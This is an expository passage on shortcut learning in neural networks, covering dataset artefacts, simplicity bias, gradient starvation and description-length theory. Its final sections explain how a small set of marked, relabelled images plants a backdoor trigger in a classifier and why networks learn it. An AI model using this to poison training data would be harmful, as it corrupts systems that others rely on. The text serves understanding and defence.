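An earlier case came from natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second must be true given the first, might be true, or contradicts it. To collect examples, researchers showed crowd workers a first sentence and asked them to write a second one of each kind. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as a sentence that must be true and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a contradiction.

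In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on only the second sentence of each example, without the premise. That should not be enough to do the task, because the same sentence can follow from one premise and contradict another. Yet the classifier was right on 67.0% of examples in the SNLI dataset, while always choosing the most common answer would have been right on 34.3%. On the more varied MultiNLI dataset, it was right on about 53%.

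The workers had used time-saving tricks. They often wrote a contradiction by adding "no" or "never", or by saying that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. To write a sentence that must be true, they used a more general word, such as "animal" for "dog", or deleted words from the first sentence. Sentences that might be true tended to be longer, because workers added a purpose or a reason. Gururangan and colleagues call these traces annotation artefacts, and stress that they don't make any single example wrong. The problem is how often each kind of sentence appears with each label.

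"Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" tested whether full models relied on the artefacts by splitting the test set into "easy" examples, which a classifier that saw only the second sentence got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. The paper concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts. I would put it more cautiously, because the hard examples may also be harder for other reasons, and the model clearly used the first sentence too. If it had merely copied the one-sentence classifier, it would have scored zero on the hard examples.

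Sagawa and colleagues later tested the conflict on MultiNLI with the language model BERT. Its accuracy was 82.5% on average but 65.7% in the worst group. Deleting examples does not easily remove the artefact. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word associated with the other two labels, so it still helps a model predict the label.

### Which hospital took the X-ray

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. The hospital an X-ray came from was therefore a strong predictor of pneumonia, and a network trained to identify the hospital was correct for more than 99.9%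 of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH.

The area under the curve, or AUC, measures accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients only by hospital reached an AUC of 0.861 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH data, because 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai but only 20% of the other images did.

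A network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from the same two and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Much of the 0.931 came from telling the two hospitals apart. When the network was tested on one hospital at a time, where knowing the hospital doesn't help rank patients, it scored 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

Zech and colleagues also varied the correlation between hospital and pneumonia. They drew samples with 10,000 patients from each of two hospitals and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, but changed how they divided the cases between the hospitals. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the two hospitals it was trained on. When one hospital's rate was roughly ten times the other's, the network scored higher on those two hospitals but not in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the network used the hospital to predict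 pneumonia, because only the link between hospital and disease had changed.

Many regions of the X-ray images in this study indicated the hospital, so covering the metal tokens that technicians place on the plate would probably not have removed the shortcut. People often retell the result as a story about these tokens, as Kirichenko and colleagues do. The tokens do stand out in the heat maps that Zech and colleagues made, but those maps come from the network that identified hospitals.

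A similar mistake occurred during the pandemic. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, a study of COVID-19 patients in Lombardy, points out that most of the papers it discusses took their x-rays of patients without COVID-19 from a collection of x-rays of children aged one to five. A network trained to distinguish these from x-rays of adults with COVID-19 could have scored well by recognising children.

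### Have newer models stopped doing this?

Most of the recent work on these benchmarks still uses old networks. In 2025, for example, Dharmasiri and colleagues used ResNet and BERT in their tests on ten datasets with known spurious features, so their results provide little evidence about the models now in use.

*Words Speak Louder?* (2026) tests current multimodal language models, which take in video and sound as well as text. Its benchmark includes 620 clips in which the speaker's words suggest the opposite of their real sentiment, as in sarcasm or a polite refusal. Every model without special training for the task scored far below chance, as expected when misleading words override the video and sound. The clips were deliberately chosen to be difficult, and the wording alone misleads a text-only model in 94.4% of them, so the result doesn't measure how often such errors occur in ordinary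 conversation. Such conflicts are rare in the standard test sets for this task, so they would barely affect an average score.

There is similar but less direct evidence for text-only models. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites 2025 work by de Leeuw and colleagues in which language models given arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols fell back on the meanings they had already learned. It also cites a finding that models do better on public mathematics tests than on equivalent unpublished ones. This makes progress hard to measure, because a higher score on an old public test for shortcuts may only mean that the test has leaked into the training data.

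Misleading cues still override better evidence in current models, but it is unclear whether this happens less than in earlier models. To find out, someone would have to give successive generations of models the same unpublished conflict test, and none of these studies reports such a comparison.

### Retraining only the last layer

If a shortcut already gives the right answer, a network might never learn the core feature. The slope for each weight is proportional to the error $p - y$, so once the network predicts the label well from the background, little error remains to make it learn about birds. If so, repairing the network would mean training all of it again.

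Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by retraining only the last layer of a classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the features from the earlier layers, much like the bird formula above. They first trained a network in the usual way on the biased data. Then they froze the earlier layers, replaced the last layer with a new one, and trained it on a small set of held-out images in which all groups were equally common. Since the new layer could only reweight features that the network already computed, any improvement on conflicting images had to come from core features that the earlier layers had already learned.

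| Dataset and spurious feature | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Celebrity hair colour, gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI, negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments, mention of a social group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The bird classifier encoded the birds well but gave the background too much weight. Its average accuracy fell because the average is weighted to match the training data's 95% correlation between bird and background, which makes the background useful for identifying the bird.

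The balanced images matter as much as the new layer. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that retraining brought no improvement when the held-out images had the same imbalance as the training set. A new last layer trained on biased data evidently picks up the bias again. They had first suspected that the benefit came from a subtler effect of how training shapes the features, but their experiments did not support this.

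The last layer does not fully account for a network's reliance on spurious features. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a standard ResNet-50 on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, and it went by shape only 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images without their usual texture raised this to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on such images gave 81.4%. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied last-layer retraining to medical data and found that it could improve results for the worst-performing group but left the model susceptible to spurious correlations. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used the same editing technique to correct Trojans and spurious correlations,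 and found that no single layer was always the best to edit.

A more basic objection is that the bird networks had learned to recognise objects on ImageNet before they were trained on the biased pictures, so they may have kept their core features for birds from ImageNet instead of learning them despite the shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained smaller networks on artificial images with two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which are easy to tell apart, and the bottom half showed something harder to distinguish, such as a coat or a dress. The bottom half always matched the label, and the top half matched it in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images.

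When the digit's correlation with the label was 100%, the networks relied on the digit completely and got 0% accuracy in the worst group. Yet when the bottom half showed clothing or another pair of digits, a probe could still recover this core feature from the network's features with high accuracy. When the bottom half showed photographs of cars and trucks, the hardest pair, the probe could not recover the core feature well at 100% correlation, but it could at 99%. So a shortcut can keep a network from learning the core feature, but in these experiments it did so only when the core feature was much harder to compute and the shortcut held in every training example.

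## Why training favours features that are easy to learn

Kirichenko and colleagues made two-part images in which the digit and the object below it each predicted the label perfectly, yet the networks relied only on the digit. The loss by itself cannot explain this, because a network that used only the object would have had an equally low loss. The path that training takes must also matter, and a model with two weights is enough to show how.

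Suppose two features both identify every road sign correctly. The first is +3 on speed-limit signs and −3 on stop signs, and the second is +1 and −1. Logistic regression, the classifier from the sticker example, has one weight per feature, and both weights again start at zero. Each photograph adds $(p - y)x$ to the slope for the weight on feature $x$. At the start $p$ is 0.5, so a speed-limit sign, whose label $y$ is 1, adds −0.5 × 3 = −1.5 to the slope for the first weight and −0.5 × 1 = −0.5 to the slope for the second. A stop sign adds the same amounts, 0.5 × (−3) and 0.5 × (−1). The first weight therefore moves three times as far as the second at this and every later step, because the same error $p - y$ multiplies both features.

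The margin $m$ is the amount by which the weighted sum favours the correct answer. Since $w_1 = 3w_2$ throughout training,

$$m = 3w_1 + w_2 = 9w_2 + w_2$$

and the first feature contributes nine times as much as the second. The factor of three enters twice, once in the growth of the weight and once when the weight multiplies the feature. If training stops at a margin of 5, where the model gives the correct answer a probability of 99.3%, the two contributions are 4.5 and 0.5. Now suppose the first feature reverses at test time. The margin becomes −4.5 + 0.5 = −4, and every answer is wrong even though the second feature still points to the right one. If the second feature reverses instead, the margin is 4 and no answer changes.

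Scale matters so much here because the two features are otherwise identical. If each were wrong on some photographs where the other was right, one pair of weights would fit best, and long training would reach it whatever the scale. Tripling a feature would only cut its best weight to a third. In deep networks, long training may not remove the effect of scale in this way. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) gives a theory in which a bias towards shortcuts is inevitable for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, but not for a linear model.

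### What makes a feature easy

That work distinguishes a feature's predictivity from its availability. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) defines predictivity as the share of examples in which the sign of the feature matches the label, so both features in the worked case have a predictivity of 1. Availability is how easily a model can extract and use a feature. Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to use available features before, or instead of, harder ones.

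In logistic regression, a feature's availability depends on its size. A deep network has to compute its features first, and researchers disagree about what makes a feature easy to compute. Some call a feature simple if it changes slowly as the input changes, others if a linear probe can decode it from the untrained network, and others if it depends on only a few directions in input space. A feature that is simple under one definition may not be simple under another.

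Availability is also hard to measure separately from predictivity. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of a shortcut rose as its correlation with the label rose. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* avoids this problem by using artificial data in which the two vary independently, and reports that availability can outweigh predictivity. On more natural images, standard vision networks relied on non-core features more than the data's statistics alone would justify.

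### Gradient starvation

In the worked case, the large feature also keeps the model from learning the small one. On its own, the small feature would need a weight of 5 to give a margin of 5, but alongside the large feature its weight stops at 0.5. The error on each photograph is $1/(1+e^m)$, where $m$ is the margin. It starts at 0.5, and the large feature soon brings it down to 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5, which leaves almost no error to change the small feature's weight.

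Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation, and Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave it a formal definition. Let $s_1$ be the strength of feature 1 and $z_2^*$ the model's response to feature 2 at the end of training. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0$$

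or in words, if making the first feature stronger leaves the model with a weaker response to the second. The worked case fits this definition. When training stops at a margin of 5, the small feature contributes $5/(s_1^2+1)$, which is 2.5 if both features have size 1, 0.5 if the first has size 3, and 0.05 if it has size 10.

Pezeshki and colleagues proved that starvation occurs when two features differ in strength and training couples them. Their proof assumes two classes and a network so wide that its internal features hardly change during training, so they also tested ordinary networks. One of these had to separate two curved groups of points. When no straight line could separate them, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a slight shift opened a narrow gap between the groups, the network learned to use only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a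 different optimiser and the usual methods against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues had shown something similar with photographs. They brightened every picture of a dog, darkened every picture of a cat and trained a standard network on the result. It correctly classified 100% of new pictures altered in the same way, but only 43.2% of unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing. The training pictures still contained whiskers and body shapes, but brightness overrode them. Without a probe, we cannot tell whether the network had encoded them at all.

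Interfering with the mechanism is a better way to test it. Pezeshki and colleagues replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. A network needs large outputs to bring its error close to zero, so the penalty leaves some error that the network can use to learn other features. They tried this on coloured digits, training the network to tell whether a digit was 5 or higher. The colour matched the label in 90% of one part of the training data and 80% of the other, while the digit's shape matched it in 75%. In the test data, the colour matched the label only 10% of the time.

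Ordinary training reached 23.7% accuracy on the test data and training with the penalty reached 68.4%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on grey digits. The penalised network had still learned the colour, and used it to classify coloured images with no digit. But its predictions from colour were less confident than the ordinary network's, so the shape could determine the prediction when both were present. On the celebrity pictures, a version of the penalty raised accuracy on the worst group from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell by about three percentage points.

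These results support starvation as a cause, with some reservations. Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge that they used the test data to choose the strength of the penalty for the coloured digits. Colour was also the better predictor in that training data, so being easy to learn was not its only advantage. The penalty would do nothing in the worked case, because with two exact copies every slope still favours the larger feature by three to one.

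### One simple feature against 249 complex ones

The small feature in the worked case keeps a tenth of the margin, but Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) found in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that a network can ignore harder features altogether. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary a classifier needs. Their simplest feature is negative for one class and positive for the other, so a single threshold is enough. In a harder one, the two classes alternate in five bands, so the classifier needs four thresholds. They built datasets from one simple feature and many banded ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly by itself.

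The researchers tested which features a trained network used by scrambling them. In each test example, they replaced the value of the simple feature with one drawn at random from the whole dataset and kept the label and the other features. The simple feature then has its usual range of values but no longer carries information about the label. If accuracy falls to 50%, the network depends on that feature. They also scrambled all the complex features and left the simple one alone. If accuracy does not change, the network does not use the complex features.

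Accuracy alone is not enough for the second half of the test. In the worked case, scrambling the small feature leaves a margin of either 4 or 5, so every answer stays correct even though the model uses the feature. Shah and colleagues therefore also compared the raw scores that determine the answers.

Scrambling the simple feature reduced the networks to guessing, while scrambling all the complex ones changed no answers and left the scores essentially the same. The most lopsided dataset had one simple feature and 249 complex ones, and a network with 2,000 hidden units still relied on the simple one alone. Networks trained on the same number of examples without the simple feature learned the complex ones and reached 100%, so lack of capacity was not the reason. Averaging the predictions of several networks did not help, since they had all learned the same feature.

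The pattern held for images that joined a handwritten 0 to a car and a handwritten 1 to a truck. Four standard deep networks relied only on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time when trained on the vehicle images alone.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proved a general version for very wide networks with one hidden layer. Suppose one threshold on one feature separates the classes, the other features need curved or banded boundaries, and all the features are independent once the label is known. Training then ends with a network that uses only the first feature, however many others there are. This happens because training such a network, if it converges, finds the largest margin possible for a given size of weights, and under these assumptions using only the simple feature achieves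 that margin. The theorem also requires a wide enough gap between the classes on the simple feature. Morwani and colleagues found that networks trained on the waterbird pictures likewise depended on only a few directions in the input, although the remaining directions also contained enough information to classify the birds.

A network can, however, use both halves of the digit-and-vehicle images. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a method for finding networks that use the vehicles. The result from Shah and colleagues therefore reflects a tendency of standard training, not a limit on what these networks can represent.

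### The cost of describing a rule

Starvation explains why the network learns the easier feature first, but not how much evidence it needs before it relies on the harder one instead. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) answers this using the principle of minimum description length, under which the best explanation of some data is the one that takes the fewest bits to write down, counting both the rule and the corrections it needs.

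Imagine two people who have the same photographs of road signs, while only one of them has the labels. She can send the other a rule for predicting the labels, followed by whatever he needs to correct its predictions. If the rule gives the true label a probability $q$, that label costs $-\log_2 q$ bits. This is nothing if the rule was certain and right, 1 bit if it gave even odds, and 6.6 bits if it gave the true label only 1%. The best rule for $N$ examples is then

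$$\hat{p}_N = \arg\min_{p}\left[\,L(p) + N \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*_x \,\|\, p_x)\right]$$

Here $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule $p$. The second term contains the average number of extra bits per label she needs when she uses $p$ instead of the true probabilities $p^*$. She describes the rule only once but needs the extra bits for every example, so a short but inaccurate rule is best for a small dataset, and a longer but more accurate one is best for a large dataset.

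Take the original town again, where 400 of 500 speed-limit signs and 10 of 500 stop signs carry a sticker. A sign with a sticker is a speed-limit sign 97.6% of the time, which leaves 0.165 bits of uncertainty about its label. A sign without one is a stop sign 83.1% of the time, which leaves 0.657 bits. Averaged over the 410 signs with stickers and the 590 without, the sticker rule costs 0.455 bits per label. The shape rule costs nothing per label, because the shape is always right in this example. Now invent some description lengths, say 50 bits for the sticker rule and 960 for the shape rule. The totals are equal when $50 + 0.455N = 960$, or in general when

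$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{core}} - L_{\text{spurious}}}{D_{\text{spurious}} - D_{\text{core}}} = \frac{960 - 50}{0.455 - 0} = 2{,}000$$

where $D$ is the excess cost per label. With the town's 1,000 photographs, the sticker rule costs 505 bits in total and the shape rule 960, so the learner should use the sticker. With 4,000 photographs, the sticker rule costs 1,870 bits and the shape rule still costs 960.

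The switch comes later if the spurious feature is a better predictor. If 490 of the 500 speed-limit signs had stickers, the sticker rule would need only 0.141 bits per label, and the switch would come at about 6,400 photographs. If the stickers predicted the label perfectly, the denominator would be zero, and no amount of data from that town would cause the switch.

The claim is that ordinary training chooses features as if the network made this calculation, though it does not. To test this, Marty and colleagues estimated $L(p)$ for a network. They took a dataset in which only one feature carried information, trained new networks on larger and larger samples of it, and added up how much worse each one did than the final network on the next batch of examples. A feature that networks learn from few examples therefore gets a short description. Estimated this way, $L(p)$ measures how easily one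 kind of network learns a feature, but it does not explain why colour is easier than shape. Still, measuring each feature alone should make it possible to predict which one a network will use when it has both.

### Coloured digits and watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested this prediction by training a small network with two hidden layers on handwritten digits, again asking whether a digit was 5 or higher. In their first experiment, the digit's shape always gave the right label, while its colour matched the label 75% of the time. Networks relied on colour when trained on few examples and on shape when trained on many. The change came at about the data size predicted from their measurements, but it was gradual, whereas the formula predicts a sudden switch.

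In the second experiment, the core feature, shape, was the simpler one. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels at random, so shape could predict at most 85% of them correctly. They also divided the images into two equal groups. Red meant "5 or higher" in one group and "below 5" in the other, so colour was useless unless the group was also known. A watermark in the last column of pixels identified the group. Each image in the first group had one of 50 random patterns, and each image in the second had one of another 50. A network that had learned all 100 patterns could combine the group with the colour to predict even the flipped labels.

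With a moderate number of examples, the networks relied on the shape. With many examples, they used the watermark and the colour instead. Using these features works better on new images from the same two groups, but it can fail on images from a source with different watermarks.

A second switch of this kind could happen with the road signs. Suppose dirt hides some of the plates, so that the shape rule needs an extra 0.1 bits per label to correct its errors. Each sign also has a small depot code, and each depot makes only one kind of sign. Learning the list of codes would take another 20,000 bits but remove the remaining errors. The rule with the codes takes fewer bits in total once there are more than 20,000/0.1 = 200,000 photographs, but it would be useless in a town with other depots.

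More data can therefore remove one shortcut and add another. Between the two switches there is a range of dataset sizes in which the core feature is the best choice, so Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the training data can sometimes protect a network. But engineers would need to know where that range lies, which requires already knowing the spurious features. More varied data has a different effect from more data of the same kind, because adding towns without stickers makes the sticker rule less efficient per label.

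The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all their settings, which varied in how well the features predicted the label and in the number of watermarks. This is strong support for the formula, but in a narrow setting. The images were 32 by 32 pixels, and the theory assumes that each candidate rule uses separate features, while real networks blend them. The framework may also explain why pretraining helps. A network that has already learned to compute shapes needs fewer new bits to describe a rule based on them, so it should come to rely on the core feature with less data. Marty and colleagues did not test this.

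The same order can appear within a single training run, where the number of examples is fixed. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained a network on coloured digits. It learned the colour rapidly at first, but the digit became dominant later, so a shortcut learned early does not always stay dominant. Adding random noise to the images strengthened the network's reliance on colour, although the noise contained no information about the label. Computing each training step from a smaller batch of examples weakened that reliance. The description-length formula has no separate term for batch size, so it could account for this effect only through $L(p)$, which depends on how the network is trained.

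### When the simple feature leaves errors

Most of the extreme results come from data in which the simple feature always predicts the label correctly. Both accounts imply that a network should behave differently when the feature is sometimes wrong, because the remaining errors give the gradient something to act on and increase the information needed to specify the labels.

*Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) tested a case where the simple feature gives only part of the answer. Each image combined a digit with a photograph of a car, truck, cat or dog, and the label was the class of the photograph. In the training images, each digit appeared with only two of the four classes. A 1, for example, always appeared with a car or a cat. Du then tested the network on every combination. It classified 99.73% of the images containing a 1 as either a car or a cat. When the 1 appeared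 with a dog, the network classified the image as a cat 99% of the time. It had used the digit to narrow the choice to two labels and the photograph to decide between them.

The network learned from the photographs mainly the distinctions that the digits didn't provide. Among images with a 1, it had to tell a vehicle from an animal, and in the test it still got this broader distinction right 96.83% of the time. It never had to use the photograph to tell a cat from a dog, because the digit was enough to separate them. Its accuracy on the four classes was 49.24%, and retraining the last layer on images without the link raised this only to 68.12%, compared with 87.75% for a network trained on the photographs alone. This agrees with the earlier finding that last-layer retraining works less well when the shortcut holds in every training example.

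A network may fail to learn a better feature even when the simple one is imperfect. Shah and colleagues also made a dataset in which the simple feature was right 95% of the time, while each complex feature, with seven bands, was always right. Their networks scored about 94 to 95% on new examples and did no better than guessing when the simple feature was scrambled. On the training data they scored between 98% and 99.9%, which is higher than the simple feature alone allows. They must have fitted the exceptions in some way that did not carry over to new examples, most likely by memorising them. Fitting the exceptions this way also reduces the training error from which the networks could have learned the complex features. Shah and colleagues tried a range of learning rates, batch sizes and other settings, and none avoided this, but they caution that some variant of training might.

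### When the preference helps

Simplicity bias is also one of the main explanations for why deep networks work. This inductive bias excludes many rules that fit the training examples but fail on new data. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes a large body of work that links simplicity bias to good performance on new data, and treats its role as varying with the kind of image task. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) calls it a key advantage for large models that forecast time series, with a trade-off in robustness.

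Starvation can have the same benefit. If the strongest feature is as reliable in use as it was in training, a network loses little by ignoring weaker ones, and it avoids fitting chance patterns in the training set. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the harmful case with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network trained on the book can learn to follow the arrows without learning chess. They argue that learning the arrows is harmful only because the network then fails to learn chess.

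This objection limits what simplicity bias can explain, because the larger feature in the two-weight model need not be the spurious one. If the shape of the sign had size 3 and the sticker size 1, the same arithmetic would protect the network from the sticker. Similarly, the simpler shape of the digits protected the networks of Marty and colleagues from the watermarks until data became plentiful. Shah and colleagues therefore hypothesise that spurious features tend to be simple. This is plausible for backgrounds, colours and single words such as "no", but false for the watermarks. A spurious feature that arises by accident may or may not be easy to learn, but someone who plants a pattern can choose an easy one.

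## Why networks also learn patterns found in few examples

Someone who plants a pattern can make it easy to compute, but can usually add it to only a small part of the data. Suppose a dataset has 50,000 images, split equally among ten classes labelled "0" to "9". An attacker picks 500 images at random, adds a small mark to each and changes their labels to "0". The mark predicts the label "0" perfectly, but it appears in only 1% of the images and doesn't help classify the rest. A preference for easy and widely useful features therefore gives no reason to expect a network to learn the mark.

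The first step of training seems to confirm this. An untrained model gives each class a probability of 0.1, so each marked image adds 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 to the slope for the weight between the mark and "0", for a total of −450. For a core feature found in all 5,000 true 0s and no other image, the total is −4,500, so its weight starts to grow ten times as fast as the mark's.

### Images on which the core features are wrong

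Once the model has learned the core features, the mark's slope becomes the larger one. About 450 of the 500 marked images came from other classes, so they are labelled "0" but show a different digit. Suppose the model gives the right label a probability of 0.99 on ordinary images, but gives "0" only 0.001 on a marked 7. The true 0s then add −0.01 each to the slope for their core feature, or −50 in total. The 450 relabelled images add −0.999 each to the slope for the mark, or about −450 in total, which makes it nine times as large as the core feature's slope.

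This is the opposite of gradient starvation, in which a strong feature removes the error from which the network would have learned a weaker one. Here the core features cause the error and cannot remove it, because thousands of ordinary 7s have the label "7" and look the same as the marked ones except for the mark.

The error remains until the mark's weight is large enough to reverse the answer. If the model gives nearly all the remaining probability to "7", then the raw score for "7" is 6.9 points higher than the score for "0". The mark must add 6.9 points to "0" to make the scores equal, and 13.8 to make the model as sure of "0" as it was of "7". Training on the unmarked images does not reduce this weight, because the weight has no effect when the mark is absent. When a new 7 has the mark, the same 13.8 points are added to "0", and the model classifies the image as "0".

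If the conflict between an image's content and its label matters, removing it should weaken the attack. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) tested this in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* by marking only images that already belonged to the target class, so that every label stayed true. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of marked images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. Even at 25% poisoning, the rate exceeded 50% for only one class. They suggest that the model can classify the images marked for training by their content, and so gains little by using the mark.

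They also checked that relabelled images have a high loss. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank a training set of 50,000 images by loss, 100 of which were marked and relabelled. About 20 of those 100 were among the 300 images with the highest loss, compared with fewer than one expected by chance.

A mark can have some influence even when an image's label doesn't conflict with the rest of the image. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a pattern to a few correctly labelled images in datasets of 50,000 or 60,000. When the pattern was random noise, one to three such images were enough to change the networks' predictions noticeably. One possible reason is that in the first training step, before the model has learned the core features, a marked image adds −0.9 to the mark's slope whether the image's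 label is true or false.

Their measure is less strict than attack success. It counts a test image if the pattern raises the probability of the target class by more than 0.1, so a rise from 0.05 to 0.2 counts even though the network's answer stays the same. The two results are compatible if a mark on correctly labelled images gains a little weight early and then stops gaining, while a mark on relabelled images has to keep gaining weight until it overrides the image's content.

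Actual training is less uniform than these slopes suggest. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) measured the information in a network's internal features during training under six kinds of attack, and found that it changed differently from one attack to another.

### The cost in bits

The description-length account leads to the same conclusion. A label to which the model gave a probability of 0.001 takes 10 bits to correct, so correcting the 450 relabelled images takes about 4,500 bits. A rule about the mark can be very short. If the mark is a block of nine black or white pixels in a 32 by 32 image, the rule needs about 10 bits for the position, 9 for the pattern and 3.3 for the label. A network can't encode the rule this compactly, but even a rule of 1,000 bits would save 3,500.

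The model could also reduce its loss without using the mark, by being less confident. If it gave "0" a probability of 1% on every image that looks like another class, the 450 exceptions would add 2,990 bits to the loss and the 44,550 correctly labelled images another 646. Memorising the exceptions as a list would take about the same total, or about 8 bits for each of the 450, whereas the rule takes the same number of bits however many images it covers. If the rule takes 1,000 bits, it is shorter than the list once there are more than about 100 exceptions.

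With $m$ relabelled images, a probability $q$ for the planted label and a description length $L_{\text{mark}}$ for the rule, the saving is

$$m \log_2 \frac{1}{q} - L_{\text{mark}}$$

At a fixed probability, the number of bits needed for the exceptions does not depend on the size of the dataset. If the same 500 marked images were in a collection of five million, their share would fall from 1% to 0.01%, but the 450 exceptions would still take 4,500 bits at a probability of 0.001. For a model with the best level of confidence, the total would rise from about 3,600 bits to 6,600, because rarer exceptions take more bits to single out.

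The share of marked images can still matter in ordinary training. Engineers often add weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to the average loss per image. The relabelled images add 0.09 bits to that average in the smaller collection and 0.0009 in the larger one, while the penalty for a given weight on the mark is the same in both. The penalty can therefore be strong enough that learning the rule lowers the total only in the smaller collection. Yang and colleagues found that weight decay and adding noise to the images each reduced the effect of their rare patterns. Fixing the number of training steps also makes the share matter, because the model is then trained on each marked image fewer times in a larger collection.

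### Networks that fit random labels

The calculation assumes that a network has enough capacity to learn a rule that is useless on 99% of the data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, measured this capacity by replacing every label in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. The images then contain no information about the labels, so a network can fit the labels only by memorising them.

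Zhang and colleagues trained Inception, a convolutional network with 1.65 million weights, on randomly labelled images. It reached 100% accuracy on the training labels and 9.78% on new images, about what guessing gives. When trained on the true labels, the same network got 86% to 89% of new images right. Training on random labels took only slightly longer and required no change in settings. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images and a thousand classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

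Fifty thousand random labels from ten classes contain about 166,000 bits, 37 times as many as the relabelled images require. Inception therefore has more than enough capacity to learn a rule about a mark. Zhang and colleagues also trained networks with only some of the labels randomised. The networks still fitted every training example, but their accuracy on new images declined steadily as the share of random labels rose. A network can learn the general pattern and memorise the exceptions at the same time.

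How much a network can memorise depends on how engineers train it. AlexNet fitted the random labels without weight decay but not with it. The larger ImageNet network still fitted about 90% of them with its usual safeguards against overfitting, so these safeguards do not reliably prevent memorisation.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes from the experiment that the functions these networks can effectively learn do not form a simple class, even though the networks do well on natural data. Despite their simplicity bias, networks can therefore learn complex functions when no simple function fits the training data.

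### When memorising improves accuracy

If memorising were useless, engineers could try to remove the ability without losing anything. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that they would lose accuracy on rare cases. He defines how far a learning method $A$ memorises the label $y_i$ of an image $x_i$ in a dataset $S$ as

$$\operatorname{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] - \Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

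This is the probability that the model $h$ gives the image's label when trained with that image, minus the probability that it does so when trained without it. A value near 1 means that the model gets the label right only because it trained on that image.

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as the different species and poses that all count as "bird". In many real datasets a few subpopulations are common and very many are rare, so some contribute only one example. That example may be an outlier that never recurs, so that memorising it is useless. It may also come from a subpopulation that makes up about one in $n$ of all cases, where $n$ is the size of the dataset, and then memorising it helps the learner classify other members of that subpopulation. One example is not enough to tell which is true, so a learner must memorise both kinds to get the benefit.

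His numerical example has 50,000 samples and 50,000 subpopulations, and the frequency of the $i$-th most common subpopulation is proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the samples are the only ones from their subpopulation. Each one the model gets wrong adds at least 0.47/50,000 to its expected error. A model that guessed their labels at random from ten classes would get nine-tenths of them wrong, which would add about 7 percentage points to the best possible error of about 15%.

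According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), later experiments on images and on text supported this theory, but it is unclear how far the theory extends to more typical datasets.

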